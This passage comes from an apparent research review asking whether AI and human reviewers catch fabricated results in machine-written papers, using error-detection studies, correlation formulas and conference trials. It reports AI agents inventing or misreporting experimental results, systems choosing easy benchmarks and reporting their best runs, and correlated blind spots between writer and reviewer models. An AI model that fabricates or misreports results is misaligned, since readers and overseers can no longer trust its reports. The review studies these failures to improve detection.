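while a reviewer that finds 12% would do so only about 32% of the time. For the output of a weak AI-scientist system, which may contain many false numbers, the choice of reviewer could therefore matter a great deal.

A result that looks too good is also one of the few signs of fabrication that a paper's text can contain, and one such result made a human suspicious in Chen and colleagues' study. But Teo and colleagues' reviewer, which has the best score on their benchmark, has instructions to ignore weaknesses that concern "unrealistic experimental results". The same sentence of the instructions also covers problems with the timeline, so the aim may have been to stop the model from objecting to anything newer than its training data, as Claude Code did when it claimed that GPT-5 didn't exist.

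Finding a contradiction doesn't guarantee that anyone will trace its cause. If a reviewer points out that the abstract gives 83.4% and the table gives 84.3%, an AI-scientist system can remove the mismatch by changing either number. Unless it checks the logs, the paper may still be wrong, with no contradiction left for the next reviewer to find.

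## How do AI reviewers compare with human referees?

In three well-known experiments, human referees found on average between a quarter and a third of the serious errors planted in medical papers. The best AI reviewers of 2026 find 70% to 80% of planted errors on their own benchmarks, and AI reviews have scored higher than human ones in several recent studies. But no study appears to have given both kinds of reviewer the same fabricated papers, so these results are better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about fabrication.

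### How many errors human referees find

Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial with ten major errors and sent it to the referees of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, sent it to 420 of the journal's referees and received 221 reports. Schroter and colleagues (2008) added nine major errors to each of three reports of randomised trials and sent them to about 600 *BMJ* referees. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* and *Keep calm and carry on* both describe this experiment.

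| Experiment | Referees | Major errors planted | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 (34%) |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 (29% to 33%) |

These averages have proved hard to raise. Godlee and colleagues found that referees did no better when they didn't know who wrote the paper or when they had to sign their reports. One journal gave its referees a self-teaching package, which slightly increased the number of errors they found, but the gain had disappeared six months later.

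Baxt and colleagues' experiment comes closest to addressing unsupported results. About two-thirds of their referees did not notice that the paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results. Finding errors did affect the verdict, however. Referees who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for the few who recommended acceptance.

The experiments involved hundreds of referees but only five manuscripts, so the averages depend heavily on how hard the errors in those manuscripts were to spot. The averages may also understate what the referees noticed, because a referee who finds two fatal flaws has enough reason to reject the paper and may not list the other seven.

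A journal also usually asks more than one person. If each referee finds 30% of the errors and they fail independently, three referees together find

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

of them. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone, as they are for AI reviewers. Still, a single AI reviewer that finds 70% of errors has a much smaller lead over a panel of three people than over one.

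Referees in the three experiments were not asked to spot invented data, and journals rarely expect referees to do so. A referee normally has the manuscript and a few hours to review it, and trusts that the authors did what they describe. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. *Peer Review*, an overview of how journals assess papers, calls the process "inept at identifying fraudulent manuscripts". It gives the example of two fraudulent stem-cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk that passed review at *Science*.

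### Two reviews of the same manuscript

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest claim for AI reviewers. They took 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university researchers feedback before they submit to a journal. The service pays its referees well and asks them to read the whole paper and be thorough. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

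Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice. For one review, it received the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human referees, but had no tools. For the other, it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review. GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company, compared the AI and human reviews. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample.

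The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion. They cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human referees'.

King and Worthington took sensible precautions against a biased judge. AI models can prefer text written by other AI models, so they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether that changed the outcome. They also checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. The human editors agreed with the result, which makes it harder to dismiss as a bias toward AI-written text.

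However, they measured the quality of the reviews, not error detection. Nobody had a list of the faults in the 124 papers, so nobody could count the ones a reviewer missed. The rate of incorrect claims covers only mistakes in the review itself. A reviewer that overlooked an invented table could still score perfectly on it if everything it wrote was true.

The referees' task also differed from a conference referee's. rapidPeer asks referees for suggestions to help the author revise, and tells them not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. Those instructions give referees even less reason than usual to ask whether the experiments took place.

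Two 2026 journal studies summarised by King and Worthington had opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human referees raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews were AI-written. The editors preferred the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on five of seven quality criteria.

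The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since one study examined the points each review raised and the other recorded an editor's opinion of the review. An editor could reasonably prefer a clear, well-organised report with fewer original observations. As King and Worthington describe them, neither study checked the reviews against a known set of errors.

In a comparison behind the CMU Paper Reviewer, a public reviewing tool, expert scientists judged every individual comment. GPT-5.2's full review matched or beat that of the top-rated human referee on 48.6% of papers, which is a higher standard than matching a typical referee. But judging the comments a reviewer made doesn't show how many faults it missed.

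### More comments, or better ones?

AI reviewers have an advantage partly because they write so much. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, compared human reviews with those of GPT-5 and two open-weight models on 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. They used the version of each paper that the referees had seen, since a revised version may already have dealt with the referees' complaints.

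They then split each review into separate concerns and measured what share of the weaknesses raised by a paper's human referees also appeared in another review. At ICLR, GPT-5 raised 52% of these weaknesses, while a single human referee raised 27% of those the other referees raised. At *Nature Communications*, the figures were 33% and 14%.

GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews, and its ICLR reviews were about 3,400 words long, compared with 450 for human ones. When Fichtl and colleagues limited every reviewer to the same number of concerns, GPT-5 and the human referees performed about equally. GPT-5's broader coverage therefore seems to come mainly from raising more points.

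Making many comments can still help a reviewer catch fabrication. If a reviewer asks where the other four runs are in just one of 36 comments, that could be enough, as long as someone reads that far and follows it up.

GPT-5 also covered serious concerns better than trivial ones, raising 46% of the weaknesses classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones. But its scores were much too generous, averaging 6.8 compared with the human referees' 4.3. The two open-weight models averaged 7.9, and their scores were almost unrelated to the human ones.

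Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, offers a possible reason for this kind of leniency. Four of the OpenAI models in Verma and Landrum's experiment accepted nearly every manuscript, and the OpenAI models showed a strong preference for benevolence and tolerance of other people's views. These traits are good in a chatbot but can make it harder for a referee to reject a paper. Verma contrasts the models' high acceptance rates with the rate of below 25% at the conference that supplied the manuscripts, but accepted papers made up a much larger share of the sample.

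If human referees seldom question whether an experiment took place, measuring an AI reviewer by its overlap with their concerns gives it no credit for raising that question, because no human concern matches its comment. The AI reviewer scores no better than one that never raises the question.

Human referees are also increasingly using AI to write their reviews, which makes those reviews a less reliable human baseline. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that an AI detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Detectors make mistakes, but if the figure is roughly right, a model probably wrote some of the reviews treated as human in Fichtl and colleagues' ICLR sample. rapidPeer's reviews are a better standard in this respect because many of them predate ChatGPT.

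### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of one of the biggest AI conferences. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that a system built on GPT-5 wrote one review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. This took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

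Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI review was clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation, so people still made all the decisions.

The system assessed a paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It was given only the manuscript.

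Authors and committee members could afterwards rate individual reviews by scoring their agreement with a list of statements from −2 to 2. They gave 5,834 responses. The AI reviews scored better than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest lead (0.67 points) for accurately identifying technical errors. The AI reviews scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

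The lead on technical errors reflects respondents' opinions about error detection, not a measurement of it. Respondents could credit a review for the errors it pointed out, but they could hardly penalise it for an error that nobody had noticed. The problem is worse with fabrication, because the author who submitted an invented number is the person most likely to know that the reviewers missed it.

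The survey results also call for caution because respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the overall averages partly compare different groups of people. When Biswas and colleagues analysed the groups separately, committee members preferred the AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

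The committee's other answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues measured error detection in a separate test, using 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. Their system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for the same model with a single prompt. No human referees took this test, so it can't show whether the system finds more errors than humans do.

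In the test, the system noticed some errors about a paper's significance but left them out of its final review. The stage that specialised in these errors identified 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

### When the authors are machines

All of these comparisons used papers written mostly or entirely by people. Agents4Science, the 2025 conference with AI authors and reviewers, is one of the few cases where both AI reviewers and human experts assessed a large set of machine-written papers.

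The conference received 253 complete submissions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every paper from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers with an average of at least 4.0 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers used both sets of reviews to accept 48.

The AI reviewers differed greatly in severity, with average scores of 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.2 from Gemini. On the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the human expert's by an average of 0.91 points, compared with 1.09 for Claude and 2.73 for Gemini.

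Those gaps imply that the experts scored the papers lower than the AI panel did. Gemini probably gave the higher score on nearly every paper. If so, the experts' average was at most about 3.3, even if Gemini gave every paper the maximum of 6. The AI panel's average for each of these papers was at least 4.0. Some of the difference between the panel and the experts is inevitable, because choosing the papers with the highest AI scores also selects those that the AI overrated.

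*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* includes one disagreement about unsupported results. Gemini called a paper on generating human-like text "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert wrote that the experiments looked either unfinished or cherry-picked because the paper didn't show a complete analysis of its three datasets. An AI reviewer of another paper noticed that an R² value was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in the table.

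These isolated examples can't show whether AI or human reviewers are better at catching fabricated results. Nobody planted errors in the submissions or traced all their results back to the experiments, so the conference measured agreement between scores, not error detection. The experts also saw only the papers that the AI reviewers rated highly, so they couldn't catch errors in the other 174.

The organisers also ran an automated search for every cited reference. It found matches for all the references in only 111 papers, or 44%. A missing match doesn't prove that a reference was invented. Still, this simple check looked outside the manuscript, which most reviewers don't do.

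The conference's code audits went further by having Claude Code read the submitted files. In its report on Jiang and colleagues' study of fabricated papers, published by Agents4Science, Claude Code found no result values typed into the code and judged that the program could probably run the experiments described. It still rated the submission high-risk because the results were missing, and it advised reviewers to ask for raw outputs, timestamps and logs.

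These are the right things to ask for when a number has no visible source. But the organisers' account of the conference doesn't report how many audits raised serious concerns or how many of those concerns were justified, so we can't calculate a detection rate to compare with the human experts'.

### What it means when people accept an AI-written paper

Human referees have also approved a few machine-written papers at ordinary venues. One was The AI Scientist's workshop paper. The company Intology reports that its system Zochi wrote another, which ACL 2025, a leading language technology conference, accepted for its main proceedings. The main proceedings are more selective than a workshop, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the referees.

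Kirgis and colleagues warn against reading much into such successes. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the one that gets in. An acceptance is even less informative about whether referees catch fabrication. It would count as a failure by the referees only if the paper contained unsupported results, and they had no way to check whether it did.

Kirgis and colleagues took the central research questions from two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for computing. Instead of an anonymous referee, an author of each original paper, who was well qualified to judge, then reviewed the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission.

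The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that went beyond the evidence and almost unreadable prose. They knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions, which may have made them harsher, but neither paper was borderline.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. One author complained that the personality traits in the first study "appear hand-picked", as the agent's reviewer had also said. In the second study, the agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work. The author called this "a huge leap", and the AI reviewer had also pointed out that the failures didn't establish the conclusion.

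The AI and human reviewers differed more in emphasis and severity. The AI reviews mixed the most damaging objections in with many small ones, and the agents treated all of the objections as about equally important. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it usually returned a "weak reject" where the human experts thought the paper should clearly be rejected.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer was the most lenient of the outside tools. It recommended accepting early drafts that led to two clear rejections, even though *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites evidence that, on average, its scores agree with a human referee's about as well as two referees agree with each other.

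Kirgis and colleagues avoid concluding that the stricter AI reviewers had good judgment. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

The study also doesn't test whether anyone can catch fabricated results, because the final papers don't seem to have contained any. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the raw records of the model's output and found no experiments or data misrepresented to support a stronger conclusion. On five occasions, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check such work, corrected it before the final draft.

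The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much worse in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, where 12 of its 15 papers contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The instruction to double-check may explain part of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues also looked only for misrepresentation that made a paper more convincing, while Lee and colleagues' judge counted any mismatch. And two papers are too few to show that the problem has gone away.

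### The comparison that is missing

Huang and colleagues came closest to directly comparing human and automated detection of fabricated results. They tested three doctoral students and a statistical classifier, but did not use whole papers or an AI reviewer. Jiang and colleagues gave whole fabricated papers to AI reviewers but not to people. The medical journals gave faulty papers to people long before AI reviewers existed, so they could not compare the two.

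A strong AI reviewer from 2026 probably finds more visible contradictions than a single typical human referee. The human figures are about 30% and the AI figures are 70% or more, and the surveys and side-by-side comparisons mostly support this inference. The exact size of the gap means little, because the human figures come from medicine and are at least 18 years old, while the AI figures come from other fields and other kinds of error. Unlike a human referee, an AI reviewer can also write dozens of comments without getting tired.

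When AI reviewers and human referees see only the paper, neither has any evidence of fabrication if the paper is consistent throughout. Any difference in how well they detect fabrication therefore has to come from fabricated papers that contain some clue.

It is not known whether AI reviewers or human referees are better at catching fabricated results in machine-generated papers. An AI reviewer can check every percentage in a long appendix. A human specialist may know from experience that a result is too good for the method, or that nobody could have run so many experiments on the equipment described. A human referee can also ask the authors for the data, and an AI reviewer could do the same if a conference let it.

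The evidence also doesn't show how often human referees make false accusations. The published results of the medical experiments count the errors that referees found, but not the sound passages they wrongly criticised. There is therefore no human rate to compare with o3's, which flags 45% of real papers as fabricated. Human referees might do far better, or they might never accuse anyone, in which case they would make no false accusations but also catch no fabrication.

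A direct test would not need to be very large. Suppose human referees catch 30% of fabricated papers that contain a clue and an AI reviewer catches 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, each group would need to review about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90

fabricated papers. They would also need, as a control, a similar number of papers that the same AI-scientist system wrote about experiments it really ran. Godlee and colleagues collected more than twice that many reports from human referees in 1998, but all of them were about the same paper.

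## Do AI reviewers miss the same errors as the models that wrote the papers?

AI reviewers miss some of the same errors as the models that wrote the papers. Language models often make the same mistakes, and in studies from 2025 the more accurate models shared more of them. But different models also find somewhat different errors, and a reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the writer. It is still unknown how much of this applies to unsupported results.

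### Three ways to share a blind spot

An AI reviewer may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the paper. In case C, a paper presents a validation accuracy of 84.3% as test accuracy. A model that treats the two scores as interchangeable could make this mistake when writing a paper and miss it when reviewing one, even if an appendix labelled the number correctly. Ding and colleagues mention an early example from ChemCrow, a 2023 system that gives a language model chemistry tools. Its developers found that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones.

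Self-preference is a different problem. A reviewer may be able to spot the error but still rate the paper too highly because its style resembles the reviewer's own writing.

A reviewer can also rely on the writer's account of what happened. If an agent has noted "all five runs complete" and then reviews its work in the same session, the review starts from that note. Claude Fable 5's completeness check had this problem because it relied on the agent's own incomplete script.

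These problems need different remedies. A model from another company may not have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model that wrote the paper, but it will start from the same false account if it receives the same notes. Using the same model in a fresh session removes the notes but leaves those gaps in place.

### What a second reviewer is worth

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of all errors, and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, their misses are independent, and if r is 1, they miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

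m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. With m = 0.3, both reviewers miss 9% of errors when r = 0 and 19.5% when r = 0.5.

One reviewer alone would miss 30%, so the second reviewer finds a further 21% of all errors if r = 0 but only 10.5% if r = 0.5. In general, it adds

(1 − r) × m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the value of a second reviewer, whatever m is.

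A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better second choice if its misses are independent of the first reviewer's. If it misses half of all errors, 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% go undetected, compared with 19.5% for the stronger but correlated reviewer. The advantage disappears if the weaker reviewer misses 65% or more of all errors.

The formula also applies to a writer and a reviewer, because the errors left in a finished paper are the ones the writer failed to notice. If the writer and the reviewer would each miss 30% of errors in general and r is 0.5, the reviewer misses 0.195 ÷ 0.3 = 65% of the errors the writer left behind. Testing the reviewer on someone else's errors would therefore greatly overstate how many of the writer's errors it catches. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a checker on the writing model's own mistakes for this reason. It also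 reports that, as of July 2026, no known study had measured such a correlation on a real pair of models.

Adding more reviewers from the same model family soon stops helping. Suppose 20% of errors are undetectable by every model in a family, and each reviewer from that family independently catches seven-eighths of the rest. One reviewer then misses 30% of errors, two miss about 21%, and adding more can never bring the share below 20%.

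The AI Scientist's reviewer merges five reviews by the same model. If n reviewers' errors all have correlation r with one another, they are worth about as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent reviewers. With r = 0.5, five reviewers count as fewer than two. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites two studies from this year that found correlated errors in panels of AI judges, one of which used this kind of measure.

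### Wrong in the same way

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the study compared 349 models and found that two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

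These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They are not values of r, which depends on how often the models are wrong together. They still matter for review, because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer is unlikely to flag it.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Agreement can also be high between models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

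Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure closer to r. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Error consistency treats two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals r in the formula for two reviewers. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gave to each option.

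Across 130 models, each compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Better models can let fewer errors through even as their mistakes become more similar. Suppose the miss rate m falls from 30% to 10% as models improve, while the correlation r between two reviewers' misses rises from 0.3 to 0.6 (all four numbers are invented). The share of errors that both reviewers miss falls from 15% to 6%. But the second reviewer adds less, because it now catches only 36% of the errors the first one misses, down from 49%.

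Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have measured whether the trends continued with 2026 models. Both trends also come mainly from exam-style questions, and answering those is a different task from comparing an abstract with a table.

### A taste for machine-written papers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported that models favour their own output over text by people or other models, which they called self-preference. They distinguished this from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from someone else's. In principle, a model can have either without the other.

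Goel and colleagues found that the preference extends to similar models. They had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

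Some of this may come from shared errors rather than preference. A judge that has learned a wrong answer will mark it correct whichever model wrote it, and it will share more wrong answers with related models.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying machine-written science. The researchers had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. The DeepSeek system designed experiments but predicted their results instead of running them, so every result in the machine-written papers was fabricated in the sense used here. The purpose, though, was to simulate peer review cheaply, not to test whether reviewers catch fabrication.

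A panel running on DeepSeek-R1 accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones. Li and colleagues then asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most strongly preferred the machine-written paper. The people chose the human paper 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33%. These pairs were extreme cases, so they don't show what people would have thought of the other papers.

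The AI reviewers also rated the machine-written papers higher when Li and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5. The effect should have disappeared if DeepSeek's reviewer had simply favoured its own family, so the preference seems to be for a style that many models share. When a model reworded 40% of human papers without changing their content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Predicted results can also look tidier than real ones, which may have raised the machine-written papers' scores.

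Revision made the problem worse. The panel initially rejected 22 of the machine-written papers. A model then revised only the manuscripts in response to the reviews, and after two rounds the panel had accepted all 22, although nobody had run the missing experiments.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), a much larger study of real reviews, found little sign of favouritism. It analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, and counted a text as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a model had produced more than 15% of it. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

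The extra 0.38 points may not be favouritism. When Sharma and colleagues compared the two kinds of review on the same paper, the difference shrank to 0.10, which could be chance. Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers are more common among the weak ones. They made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated papers and 2.2% of the highest-rated. One analysis did still find some favouritism towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality.

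The two studies are compatible. A person who asks a model to help with the wording still does the research and can overrule the model's opinion, whereas Li and colleagues studied papers and reviews with no such person involved. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews by itself, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, regardless of quality. A reviewer this lenient would let a fabricated paper through whether or not it preferred machine-written text.

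### A fresh session, or a different model

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of shared context. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed them either in the session that had produced them or in a new one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of comments that matched a planted error.

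A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh one. Starting a fresh session therefore helps if the alternative is a repeat review in the same session, which is how some self-review stages work, but these results are not good evidence that it helps with the first review.

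In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) then added reviewers from other companies. One fresh Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant, so these results don't show that the gain came from GPT-5.4's independence.

In Song's data, the mixed pair's reviews found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, which puts r, the correlation between their misses, at about 0.31. For any two of the three Claude reviews, r was at least 0.35. If GPT-5.4's misses had been as correlated with Claude's as the second Claude review's were, the mixed pair would still have found between 52% and 56% of the errors. Most of the 14-point gain therefore seems to come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors, and a smaller part from its finding different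 ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, brought no clear benefit. It scored between 24% and 27%, below Claude's fresh review. The outside reviewers also made 1,995 comments that matched no planted error. Of these, 136 wrongly claimed that some tool or feature didn't exist, the same mistake Claude Code made about GPT-5.

The type of material may also matter. Claude's fresh reviews had the highest F1 on its own code, but on the tutorials every set-up with an outside reviewer scored higher than every set-up with Claude. Song did not test these differences for significance.

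The study has serious weaknesses. A program matched comments to errors using Korean keywords, but many of the Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Song also discarded one run of same-session reviews after finding that 92% of its comments appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Nobody could confirm that the comments were real model output, which is the same difficulty an auditor faces with a machine-generated paper.

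Most importantly, Claude planted the errors, according to Song's logs. It described each fault and gave the correct answer, so it could evidently recognize these as errors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mistakes that a model makes because it can't recognize them as mistakes.

### Reviewing a model's real mistakes

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) used errors that the writing model had actually made. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer, and Gemini could revise each rejected solution once.

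| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (the same model) | 85% | 35% | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b (a different model) | 56% | 2% | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (different and much weaker) | 4% | 0% | 52 |

If models were simply blind to their own mistakes, Gemini should have rejected the fewest wrong answers. It rejected the most, but it also rejected a third of its right ones. A rejection by Gemini multiplied the odds that the answer was wrong by about 2.5, while a rejection by gpt-oss-20b multiplied them by about 29. (That second figure is very rough, since gpt-oss-20b rejected only one right answer.)

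Gemini wrongly rejected 18 of its own right answers, but this did little damage because it changed only three of them, all to wrong answers. A writing model that changed its answers more often after a rejection would have lost more right ones.

Only the improvement from 52 to 64 is statistically significant, and the gap between 58 and 64 could be chance. The test also doesn't show whether gpt-oss-20b did well because it was a different model or because it was a better judge of mathematics, since Llama was also independent but was useless. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) treats shared failures and a gap in ability as separate causes of the same blind spot, and Llama's results fit a gap in ability.

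### Evidence that models differ

Nguyen and colleagues, among others, found that pooling several models' reviews catches more planted errors than the best single model does. This is the best argument for using several models, but some add much more than others. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 commented on an average of 6.4 paragraphs per paper that no other model flagged, compared with only 0.7 for Claude Opus 4.7.

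On a set of real conference papers, human referees raised about nine concerns per paper that none of the AI systems raised, mostly about things like novelty, scope and motivation. This makes a human a useful second reviewer, but these concerns have little to do with whether an experiment took place.

Benchmarks of planted errors may also overstate how often one model catches errors that another misses. Nguyen and colleagues used a Gemini model to create the errors and a Claude model to discard unsuitable ones, and they warn that the resulting benchmark may favour errors that language models detect easily. An error that no model detects is unlikely to get into such a benchmark, so the benchmark can't measure how many such errors all the reviewers would miss.

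An older paper, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), had several models evaluate economics papers and found that they varied considerably in how well they detected fake, AI-generated ones. The most effective method combined one model's quality ratings with another's assessment of whether an AI had written the paper. Because the two models had different tasks, the benefit may have come from adding a second task rather than a second model.

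### Has anyone varied both the writer and the reviewer?

No published experiment appears to have measured how often each of several AI reviewers catches unsupported results from each of several AI writers. Jiang and colleagues used only GPT-5 as the writer and only OpenAI models as reviewers, so they couldn't tell whether another company's models would have done better. Li and colleagues tried four kinds of reviewer on papers by one system, but they measured the scores the reviewers gave, not how often they caught unsupported results.

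Zhang and colleagues varied both the writing and the reviewing agents, but their published comparison covers the scores the agents gave each other's papers, not whether they noticed the mismatches between the papers and the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a second judge, which they say is too few to isolate any effect of the judge's vendor.

A suitable experiment would need at least two models, each writing a set of papers and reviewing all the sets. The table uses invented percentages to show what the results might look like.

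| Unsupported results missed | In papers by model A | In papers by model B |
|---|---|---|
| By reviewer A | 50% | 40% |
| By reviewer B | 60% | 70% |

In this example, the models miss an average of 60% of the unsupported results in their own papers and 50% of those in each other's. Each model appears once as writer and once as reviewer in both averages, so the ten-point difference measures the effect of reviewing one's own work. But model A should still review its own papers if B is the only alternative. Although B is independent of A, it is a worse reviewer and misses 60% of A's unsupported results, while A misses 50%.

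All four cells would be close to 100% in paper-only review for fabricated numbers that fit the rest of the manuscript, however different the models were. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* suggests using a different model family to make a checker's misses less like the writer's, but also giving the checker a different source of evidence.

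## Do AI reviewers catch more when they can see the code, logs and data?

AI reviewers catch considerably more faults when they can read the code and logs behind a paper. In the most direct comparison, a model barely beat guessing when it had only the paper, but was right about four times in five when it also had the code and logs. These help most when they contradict the paper. If the logs contain the same false number as the paper, checking one against the other will make the number look genuine.

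### The same reviewer with and without the files

Luo and colleagues made this comparison with research projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They tested for four faults that can make a result look better than it is. A system can choose easy benchmarks, the standard datasets for comparing methods, or report only the metrics on which its method does well. It can also leak test data into training, so that the model is tested on examples it was trained on. Finally, it can try many versions and report the one with the best test score, which Luo and colleagues call post-hoc selection bias.

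A finished paper may show no sign of these faults. In a separate experiment, The AI Scientist v2 had to choose four benchmarks out of 20. When it could see the best previous score on each, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. A reader who sees four respectable results can't tell which other benchmarks were available.

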